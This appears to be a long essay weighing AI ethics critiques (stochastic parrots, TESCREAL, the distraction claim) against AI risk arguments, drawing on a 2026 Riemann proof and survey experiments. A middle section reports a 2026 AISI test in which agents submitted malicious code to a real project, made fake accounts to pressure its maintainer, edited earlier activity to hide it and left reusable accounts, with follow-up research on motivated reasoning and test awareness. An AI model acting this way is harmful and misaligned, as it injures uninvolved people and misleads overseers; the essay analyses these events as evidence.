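The book is much more dismissive of AI's capabilities. Bender and Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". They see people who fear powerful AI and people who sell it as contributing to the same hype. According to the publisher's description, they think computers are "definitely not" about to become better than humans at everything.

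They may still be right about "everything", which is a high bar. Grouping fear with salesmanship is a bigger problem, because the case for instrumental convergence doesn't depend on any company's claims. Omohundro made it before companies were selling chatbots. By 2025, companies were selling agents that wrote and ran programs, so it was no longer speculative to ask what happens when a text generator can act on its output.

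These are the views of particular authors. Gebru did not co-write *The AI Con*, and many AI ethics researchers have not stated an opinion about what language models understand.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic's models had produced it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

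The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They compared the theorem with the library's existing statement to make sure the code hadn't proved something easier under the same name. They also ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

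The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced the news under the title "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". Many readers missed the irony and scolded him for insulting the models.

Bender and colleagues could accept the proof and keep their view of meaning. Lean checks only whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so one can approach writing a Lean proof by manipulating form. But then manipulating form is enough to settle what was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anyone who took "only form" to imply that models could never do much was wrong.

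Some critics have stopped asking whether models can do such things and now ask what the results are worth. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight. That is a serious view about the purpose of mathematics, but it has no bearing on whether a capable system is dangerous, because a result can harm people who don't understand it.

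Mathematicians who objected to the announcement made an argument closer to those of the AI ethics community. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that nobody could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. It also doubted that any mathematician could be certain the proof was correct, though the Lean certification came a few hours later. It called such programs "instruments of power in scientific research" and demanded democratic oversight of the companies that control them. The criticism about power depends on the models being capable, because a company gains little scientific power from a model that can't do science.

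In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a more alarming conclusion from Yudkowsky, who thinks the methods behind the proof should generalise to anything that can be definitely tested, including improving AI itself. Yudkowsky compares the proof to a company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. This isn't weapons-grade, but the same production line might reach that level.

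The comparison holds only if the trend continues. A proof checker gives a clear answer at every step, and some AI research has similarly clear tests, such as whether a program runs faster. Many other goals have no such test. The proof is therefore strong evidence about tasks with checkable answers and weaker evidence about other tasks. It gives no information about what a system will do to people while pursuing a task.

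### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Summerfield and colleagues work, tested whether models could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs.

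In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Separately, an agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

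Nobody had asked the agents for false identities or reusable accounts, but these were useful for the task, as the theory of instrumental convergence would predict. AISI calls the deception a by-product of pursuing the task. The behavior only partly matches the theory, though, because no agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

The difficulty of the task also seems to have mattered. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In others, it had the instructions it needed and still exceeded its permitted limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes another case, in which models compromised a platform that developers use to share AI models. OpenAI first treated this as a security problem, then concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned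 strategies to solve hard tasks.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it may simply have been mistaken. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, using a simulator in place of the internet, and separately asked it about the situation.

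After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but even after 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly ruled out attacking, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Bender and colleagues warned against reading beliefs and intentions into a model's text. This result gives that warning some support, because what Mythos 5 said about the maintainer poorly predicted what it would do. But this mismatch makes the model more dangerous, since a supervisor who relies on its answers will be misled.

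Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning". It often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use those too. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. Summerfield and colleagues had criticised scheming research for relying on anecdotes and lacking controls. The follow-up is better on both counts, because the researchers changed the facts systematically and compared several models. It still depends heavily on models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour.

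The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model faced a hacking challenge and could attack an uninvolved outsider:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
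| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attacked, mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail. This fits the premise about competence, since a model restrained only by obstacles may become dangerous when it learns to overcome them. Attack rates rose with capability from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

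The later Anthropic models don't fit the pattern. Their training may have made them better behaved, which would mean that misconduct doesn't have to increase with capability. But they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it may have treated the attack as fictional.

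An AI ethics researcher could also read the incident as an institutional failure, and AISI's own account supports this. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It also didn't ask the maintainer to take part in an experiment, just as Uber didn't ask the people who crossed roads in Tempe. But AISI failed to set limits because it didn't expect a model to do this. Taking the argument about risk from capability seriously would have given it a reason to set them.

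AI ethics researchers had published little that would have helped AISI expect it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose collection of papers runs to July 2025, describe the ethics papers as mainly about injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers as attempts to anticipate what capable systems might do.

### Harm from systems that don't work

AI ethics researchers had good reasons to concentrate on AI systems that didn't work. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Raji, Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Selbst, begins with people harmed by such systems. Brian Russell was one of more than 20,000 people whom a Michigan system falsely flagged for unemployment fraud. He had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

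Raji and colleagues complain that researchers and policymakers discuss whether an AI system's values are right before asking whether it works. They sort failures of AI systems into four kinds. Some products attempt an impossible task, such as identifying criminals from their faces. Others are badly engineered, break down when people start using them, or lack abilities the seller advertised.

More capability would help with some of this. Suppose a state checks 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A tool that catches 95% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims will flag 950 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. A tool that catches 99% and wrongly flags 1% will flag 990 of each. The better tool does much less damage, though half of the people it accuses are still innocent. In this example harm falls as the tool becomes more competent, whereas in the risk-from-capability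 argument harm rises with competence.

These are different harms with different causes, so there is no contradiction. A program can't read criminality from a face, however capable it is, because a face doesn't contain that information. A benefits office can't learn whether its fraud detector works from AI's success in mathematics. Safety researchers who talk about AI as a single thing that grows steadily more capable tend to miss this. Ethics researchers make the corresponding mistake when they treat the products that fail as typical of everything a lab might build.

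### From capability to catastrophe

People can accept the 2026 record without expecting catastrophe. Mythos 5 was very capable at hacking, but a careful maintainer stopped its worst attack. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. That could be evidence of how close the attacks came to succeeding, or that ordinary precautions work and are worth strengthening.

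Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan take roughly the second view in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving fast. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this would produce superintelligence. But they think the speed of AI's effects will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and on open-ended ones, which directly challenges Yudkowsky's production line. They mainly recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

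This argument about slow adoption is a much better reply to the safety community than denying that the models can do much, because new capability results don't refute it. But an agent with internet access can affect people whose institutions have not adopted it. The maintainer Mythos 5 targeted, for example, had not chosen to use it. Slow adoption protects hospitals and courts from their own mistakes with AI, but does less to protect them from someone else's agent. Resilience would help with that, which may be why Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence.

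### A FAccT paper that took up the argument

At least one paper at the AI ethics community's main conference drew on the capability argument. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Alan Chan and colleagues argued that fairness researchers should anticipate harms from systems that act with growing independence. They named four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination: people tell it what to achieve without specifying how, it affects the world without a human in between, it acts as if pursuing a goal, and it plans over long periods. They avoided the question of whether a machine can really be an agent.

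Each of these is a matter of degree, and a researcher can look for it without deciding whether the system understands anything. Chan and colleagues warned of harms that are delayed or spread across society, often at the expense of marginalised people. They also warned of people collectively losing power to such systems. But they insisted that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from the people who build and use it, which answers a common worry in the AI ethics community that talk of autonomous machines gives companies an excuse.

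Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, helped write the paper, so people from the safety side brought in some of these ideas. But reviewers at FAccT accepted it, which suggests that the community was open to the argument when it was framed in terms of harm and accountability. The agent that attacked the software project three years later had all four characteristics. AISI had given it a goal without ruling out deception, connected it directly to the internet and let it work for many steps without anyone watching.

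## Is the TESCREAL critique sound, and what can it show about claims of AI risk?

Some AI ethics researchers distrust arguments about dangerous AI because of where those arguments came from. Bristow and colleagues report that these researchers think the ideologies behind AI safety research undermine its moral and intellectual legitimacy. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the fullest case for this view in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

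TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance the human body and mind, perhaps until our descendants are no longer human. The Extropians were the first organised transhumanists. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to cause a sudden break in history, and cosmists hope our descendants will spread through the universe and re-engineer it. Rationalists, who gathered around LessWrong, try to reason better. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can. Longtermists think our effect on the far future is one of the most important considerations in ethics, and some think it outweighs nearly everything else.

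Gebru and Torres make five main claims:

1. The seven ideologies form a bundle, with overlapping members, funders and hopes.
2. They descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement.
3. They drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can.
4. The language of safety helps the companies in that race avoid accountability.
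5. Researchers should build "well-scoped" systems, which have a defined job, instead of AGI.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. None of them implies that powerful AI would be harmless. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres consider any attempt to build an "everything system" inherently unsafe.

### Do the seven ideologies form a bundle?

The main evidence that the ideologies form a bundle is that the same people were involved in several of them. Nick Bostrom wrote to the Extropian mailing list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and helped found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, June 2023) compares the ideologies to towns that have sprawled into one another. Their followers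 also tend to expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article for a magazine close to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan argues that the concept helps outsiders see what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Andreessen wants AI developed quickly and Eliezer Yudkowsky wants research on it to stop indefinitely, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will shape the future more than most technologies. American Democrats and Republicans similarly agree that voters should choose their leaders. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share the premises of a debate as if they shared all their beliefs, when an effective altruist may well worry about AI without wanting anyone to become posthuman.

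Torres's definitions make this mistake easy. In the June 2023 article, Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later as anyone with links to more than one. A LessWrong reader who gives to malaria charities through an effective altruist group would meet the later definition but might not meet the earlier one.

Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who want a left-wing futurism, go further than Brennan. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, they call the TESCREAL account a conspiracy theory that lumps together incompatible philosophies. Some of the ideas are hard to combine. Extropians wanted free markets rather than governments to steer the future, while Yudkowsky supports an international treaty on AI backed by the threat of military strikes. But Yudkowsky was once an Extropian, so incompatible doctrines can attract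 the same person at different times.

The evidence supports an overlapping social network much better than a shared creed. Someone's place in the network doesn't show whether they want AGI soon, later or never. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, similarly says that longtermism can lead people to criticise AI development as an existential risk or to defend AGI as necessary for humanity's future.

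### Do they descend from eugenics?

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock through selective breeding. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, links eugenics to transhumanism through the biologist Julian Huxley. In 1957 Huxley wrote that the human species could "transcend itself", and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres describe modern transhumanism as part of a second wave of eugenics. The first wave tried to control who had children, and California sterilised people by force until 1979. The second would make enhancement a personal choice, though Torres expects it to restrict freedom in practice.

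Gebru and Torres also argue that the old prejudices survived. In one of the Extropian messages that Torres found, Bostrom claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised for a slur in the message but, Torres writes, did not withdraw the claim. Torres adds that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, a writer notorious for his views on race and intelligence.

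The link from eugenics to transhumanism is well documented, but the link to the other ideologies is looser. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 Truthdig conversation with Torres, Gebru said that rationalists and effective altruists don't have to be transhumanists, though she thought an urge to maximise some quantity ran through the whole bundle. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, names 19th-century Russian Cosmism as another ancestor of the movement.

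The evidence about present attitudes relies on striking examples, a weakness that Summerfield and colleagues also found in research on scheming. Torres described their first article on the subject as a catalogue of some of the more egregious examples. A catalogue can prove that such views exist, but it can't show how common they are. Measuring that would require asking AI safety researchers and other computer scientists the same questions.

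If prejudice is common, it could affect which harms a community looks for. Silva extends the TESCREAL critique by arguing that the "humanity" these movements promise to liberate does not include Black people. This would fit Silva's finding that safety abstracts hardly ever mention race, but ordinary specialisation could also explain the finding.

### Do they drive the race to build AGI?

People from these movements helped found and fund AGI research. Ben Goertzel, a cosmist, co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007. Shane Legg, who suggested the term to him, later co-founded DeepMind with early money from Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. DeepMind's founders secured Thiel's investment after the 2010 Singularity Summit. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and $500 million of the first $704 million it raised came from companies run by Sam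 Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist.

This is good evidence that the bundle helped to start the leading AI companies, but weaker evidence that it drives them now. Torres's Truthdig article accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit, and calls the ideologies an equally integral part of the explanation. But by 2023 Microsoft had reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI, more than 300 times the Open Philanthropy grant, and an investor can want a return on that much money without sharing the ideologies.

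Some of the financial links are also weak. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under xAI, Musk's AI company, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI.

Seth Lazar has made a historical objection, though he is also a critic of the AI safety community and, with Alondra Nelson, criticised its technical agenda in 2023. When RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) brought Torres's account back into the news in May, Lazar called the account "highly polemical" and said that it ignores strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which answers the complaint about tone but not the one about history.

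Gebru and Torres's own chronology gives Lazar some support. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched the field already aimed at machines that could do the most advanced human thinking. Huxley's essay on transhumanism came two years later, and the Extropians organised only in 1988. Gebru thinks AI has had eugenicist undertones going back to its founders. Even if she is right, people wanted human-level machines before most of the seven ideologies existed, so the bundle can't be the original source of that ambition.

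### Does talk of safety help companies avoid accountability?

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper, Gebru's institute DAIR accuses the movement to build AGI of using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. Gebru and Torres point out, for example, that workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, while the company presented itself as working for everyone's benefit. They also quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who answered a question about present harms such as biometric surveillance by saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

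A writer closer to the AI safety community has noticed the same pattern. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, describes "safety-washing" by AI companies. Company leaders warn that powerful models could be catastrophic, then argue that they must build the benevolent version before someone worse builds the dangerous one.

This claim accurately describes how some companies talk. It can't show that the warnings are false, because a company can profit from a true warning. But the company's interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, just as a burglar alarm company's interest is a good reason to get crime figures from somebody else.

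### Are well-scoped systems the better course?

Gebru and Torres object to AGI mainly because it can't be fully tested. An engineer can test a program that detects one crop disease because she knows what inputs to expect and what counts as an error, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a program that is supposed to do anything. Their example is Galactica, which Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers and solve maths problems, among other tasks. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days, after users had got it to generate authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism.

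AGI is also an unclear goal. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, while other definitions use the cognitive abilities of an educated human or the ability to learn in any environment. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) draws on this disagreement to argue that researchers should stop organising the field around AGI. Neither objection depends on who first wanted to build AGI.

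The testing problem appeared again in AISI's tests in July 2026, when agents did things that nobody had thought to rule out. But a system with a narrow job can also be unsafe, as Michigan's fraud detector and Uber's test car were. Testers can also check a general system for particular dangers, even though they can't check for every one.

Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than to the AI companies on what to build. Yudkowsky would pause AI research indefinitely, and according to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium that might be permanent. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks people should still build AGI if they can align it with human values.

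### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a belief because of its origin, without examining the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy. For example, the eugenicist Galton developed correlation and regression, which researchers now use to check whether an algorithm discriminates. Their results are no less reliable because of his views.

The same is true of the argument that AI's capabilities create risk. A critic can test its premises without knowing anything about Huxley. In AISI's tests, for example, an agent attacked a software project, and it would have done so whether or not transhumanists had ever worried about AI.

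*Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Gebru and Torres's method of tracing ideas to their origins to their own critique, and traces their talk of a secular religion to Christian theology of the early and mid-20th century. If that origin is no reason to reject the TESCREAL critique, then a claim about AI risk shouldn't be rejected for having eugenic origins.

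Brennan thinks that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts. On this view, people who expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years worry about AI, those who don't expect this worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Whether this is right depends on how much a policy would reduce the risk. With about eight billion people alive today, a policy that cut the chance of their extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million people on average, so nobody would need to accept longtermism to think it worthwhile. A policy that cut the chance by one in a billion would save eight people on average. It would look like an overriding priority only to someone who also counted future people, and Bostrom estimates that there could be $10^{58}$ of those.

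So the philosophy matters when the probabilities are tiny. Torres is right that astronomical numbers can make almost any present harm look small. But Brennan replies that people who worry about AI generally expect it long before 2100, and that longtermist philosophers mostly treat arguments that rely on tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve.

### When origins do matter

The origin of a belief is relevant when someone offers the belief itself as evidence. Most people can't assess technical arguments about AI, so they ask how many experts accept them. That number is weaker evidence if people become experts in the subject because they already accept the arguments.

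Suppose that an outsider who studies a claim about AI risk will accept it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. If she accepts it, the odds that it is true go up by a factor of three. Now suppose that in a community built around the claim, a share $s$ of the members would accept it either way. Perhaps somebody recruited them for believing it, or their funders and friends believe it. The rest judge it as the outsider does. Each member's acceptance then multiplies the odds by

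$$\frac{s+0.6(1-s)}{s+0.2(1-s)}$$

With $s=0.8$, this is $0.92/0.84$, or about 1.10. Twelve such members would have to accept the claim to match one outsider's acceptance, and more if their errors were correlated. But a member's rejection halves the odds, just as an outsider's does, because only members who judge on the merits ever reject the claim. Selection therefore makes agreement weak evidence for a claim, but never evidence against the claim.

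In May 2023, after Yoshua Bengio had written about "rogue AI", Gebru posted that he had decided "to FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle (People of Color in Tech, 2023). Part of her evidence was that he prominently cited Bostrom. If she meant this as a reason to doubt his argument, she committed the genetic fallacy, because citing Bostrom doesn't make any step in the argument wrong.

Bengio's opinion should carry more weight as testimony than a typical member's, because recruitment can't easily explain it. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres recalls that longtermists had struggled to convince Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton that superintelligence mattered, and Gebru agrees that Bengio had not been in the bundle. She says that he changed after talking to Tegmark, and wonders whether scientists take up such views to feel important. But Bengio might also have heard a good argument from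 Tegmark, so their conversation is compatible with either explanation.

Famous converts can still mislead, because people who aren't persuaded by an argument seldom make the news. With the probabilities above, two converts among three outsiders multiply the odds by $3\times3\times0.5=4.5$, but two among ten multiply them by $9\times0.5^8\approx0.035$, which is strong evidence against the claim. Gebru mentions two people close to Bengio who disagree with him or distrust the movement: his brother, who used to be her manager, and Kyunghyun Cho, who once worked for Bengio. To learn much from converts, we would need to know how many other outsiders studied the argument and rejected it.

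Torres changed their mind in the other direction. They say they left longtermism after reading scholars who weren't white men, finding its arguments about population weaker than they had hoped, and studying utopian movements that turned violent. These may be good reasons to reject a moral theory, but they have little bearing on how likely a capable system is to escape control, so Torres's departure counts as dissent only about longtermism.

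### How the AI safety community forms its beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) made a more careful version of this criticism in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They examined where the AI safety community now forms its beliefs rather than where its ideas originated, and focused on four places: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that the community's recruitment and its production of knowledge reinforce each other.

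Suppose a career adviser tells students that AI is the world's most pressing problem, and those who are convinced join the field. Some of them publish forecasts, which the adviser shows to the next students. A prize for the best criticism might bring in outsiders, but judges from the community will decide which criticisms are good. Even if everyone involved is honest and careful, the number of people who believe in the risk will grow faster than the evidence for it.

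There are also signs of direct selection. Torres describes a former effective altruist's report that the movement's leaders had tested a system for scoring members. Members would have lost points for an IQ below 120 or for working on global poverty or climate change, and gained them for working on longtermist causes such as AI safety. Leaders who promoted people by such a score would soon be surrounded by colleagues who shared their views on AI, whether or not those views were correct.

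The Transformer article describes similar filters in AI safety today. A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for much of the training of new researchers. To join the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, new members must win the trust of existing ones, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said that taking someone he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences, and he reported that one of their answers was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

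These habits have a practical justification. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time given the pace of AI. But language-processing researchers complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, kept reinventing existing methods because they didn't engage with mainstream conferences.

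Some of the selection works against alarm. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Safety researchers at such a company may think AI is more dangerous than they are free to say in their papers. Their published work could then understate the risks, even while recruitment leads to too much agreement about those risks.

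All this evidence comes from interviews, examples and a study of the community's practices. It shows that selection takes place, but it isn't enough to estimate $s$. To do that, a researcher could record people's opinions before they apply to a training programme, then follow both those who get in and those who don't. The programme would be changing minds if the two groups started with the same opinions and later diverged, and selecting people who already agreed if the groups differed from the start.

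### Does the AI ethics community select its members too?

People who think algorithmic bias is a minor problem are unlikely to spend years writing papers for FAccT. Agreement at FAccT that bias is serious is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, as is agreement among AI safety researchers about extinction risk. Reviewers and supervisors who share their field's belief could strengthen this selection effect.

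Personal dislike can also limit what a critic reads. Gebru said that the way effective altruists talked about saving humanity had long irritated her, and that she reads such writings only when she absolutely has to, because her job is to build technology. That is understandable, but someone who reads opponents reluctantly is more likely to know their worst passages than their best arguments.

There are two reasons to expect selection to do less damage in AI ethics. The first is that the community seems less tightly connected. AI safety relies heavily on a few donors, while AI ethics researchers have depended more on universities and companies. In Roytburg and Miller's network, ethics authors were also more loosely linked to one another than safety authors. Shared errors may therefore spread less easily, although people also learn from papers by strangers. But depending on companies creates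 another form of selection, because an employer can get rid of critics, as Google did with Gebru.

The other reason is that many claims in AI ethics don't rest on anyone's judgment. Sceptics could check *Gender Shades* by running the same photographs through the same products, so they didn't need to count how many people believed it. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way, so people who want to use one have to ask who made it and how those forecasters came to their views. Experiments like AISI's give safety researchers more claims that outsiders can check.

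But measurements don't settle which harms deserve the most attention, or what language models will be able to do in ten years. AI ethics researchers also rely on their colleagues' judgment for those questions, so the test that Ahmed and colleagues applied to AI safety would be just as useful at FAccT.

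## Does concern about extinction draw attention from present harms?

According to the distraction claim, attention to existential risk draws attention or resources away from harms AI already causes. This is a causal claim, so it can be tested. Critics have made it about public concern, about money and research effort, and about government policy, and it could be true of one and false of the others.

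Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper) said in 2024 that talk of an existential threat takes the focus off things that matter now. Joy Buolamwini had warned in October 2023 that such talk shifts money as well as lawmakers' attention. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had raised the worry about money in *Nature* in 2016. *Nature*'s editors made a similar argument in a June 2023 editorial, which called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and called for action on "actual risks". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers that editorial. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords later said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. The Lords didn't rule out a catastrophe.

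Nick Clegg also made the claim when he was Meta's president of global affairs. Meta builds large models and would gain if regulators did not restrict future ones, so a company can have an interest in either side of this argument.

### The form of the argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction claim as a formal argument. They aren't neutral. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, and Carina Prunkl later became a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*. Their version has two premises:

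1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it leads companies to frame public debate around future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument succeeds if they are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. For example, funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise than talk of existential risk, and it also explains why more people began to worry about extinction.

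Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased and toxic text from training data could reduce present harms without making a system less likely to escape control, so a regulator with a limited budget might have to choose between the two goals.

This reconstruction is easier to attack than the distraction claim itself because it requires all four effects, when any one of them would make the claim true. If politicians neglected bias because they were worrying about extinction, for example, the claim would be true even if investment had never risen. Many of the objections also concern the lack of a demonstrated causal link, which leaves the claim unproven but doesn't refute it.

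Even if concern about extinction does draw attention from present harms, that doesn't settle what people should work on. A hospital that moves nurses from a sprain clinic to an epidemic ward takes care away from people with sprains, but it may be right to do so. Erich Grunewald, whose evidence Swoboda and colleagues cite, thinks the two sides should instead argue about how big the risks are.

### Public concern

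Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real news items in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated outcomes such as biased decisions and human extinction. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

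The catastrophe headlines did make people take catastrophe more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. If this concern crowded out others, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
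| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large, and the adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Only the rise in February is clearly significant.

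The one fall, in May, just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The June experiment didn't reproduce it, but the two estimates differ by 0.53 points, or at least 2.5 standard errors, which is large for a chance difference. Half of the May participants were British. Each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while June participants rated all of them. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

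A result that isn't significant can hide a real effect if the experiment is too small, but the June experiment was large enough to show that reading five headlines about catastrophe distracted participants very little, if at all. Its published effects and unadjusted P values imply 95% confidence intervals that exclude a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point ratings.

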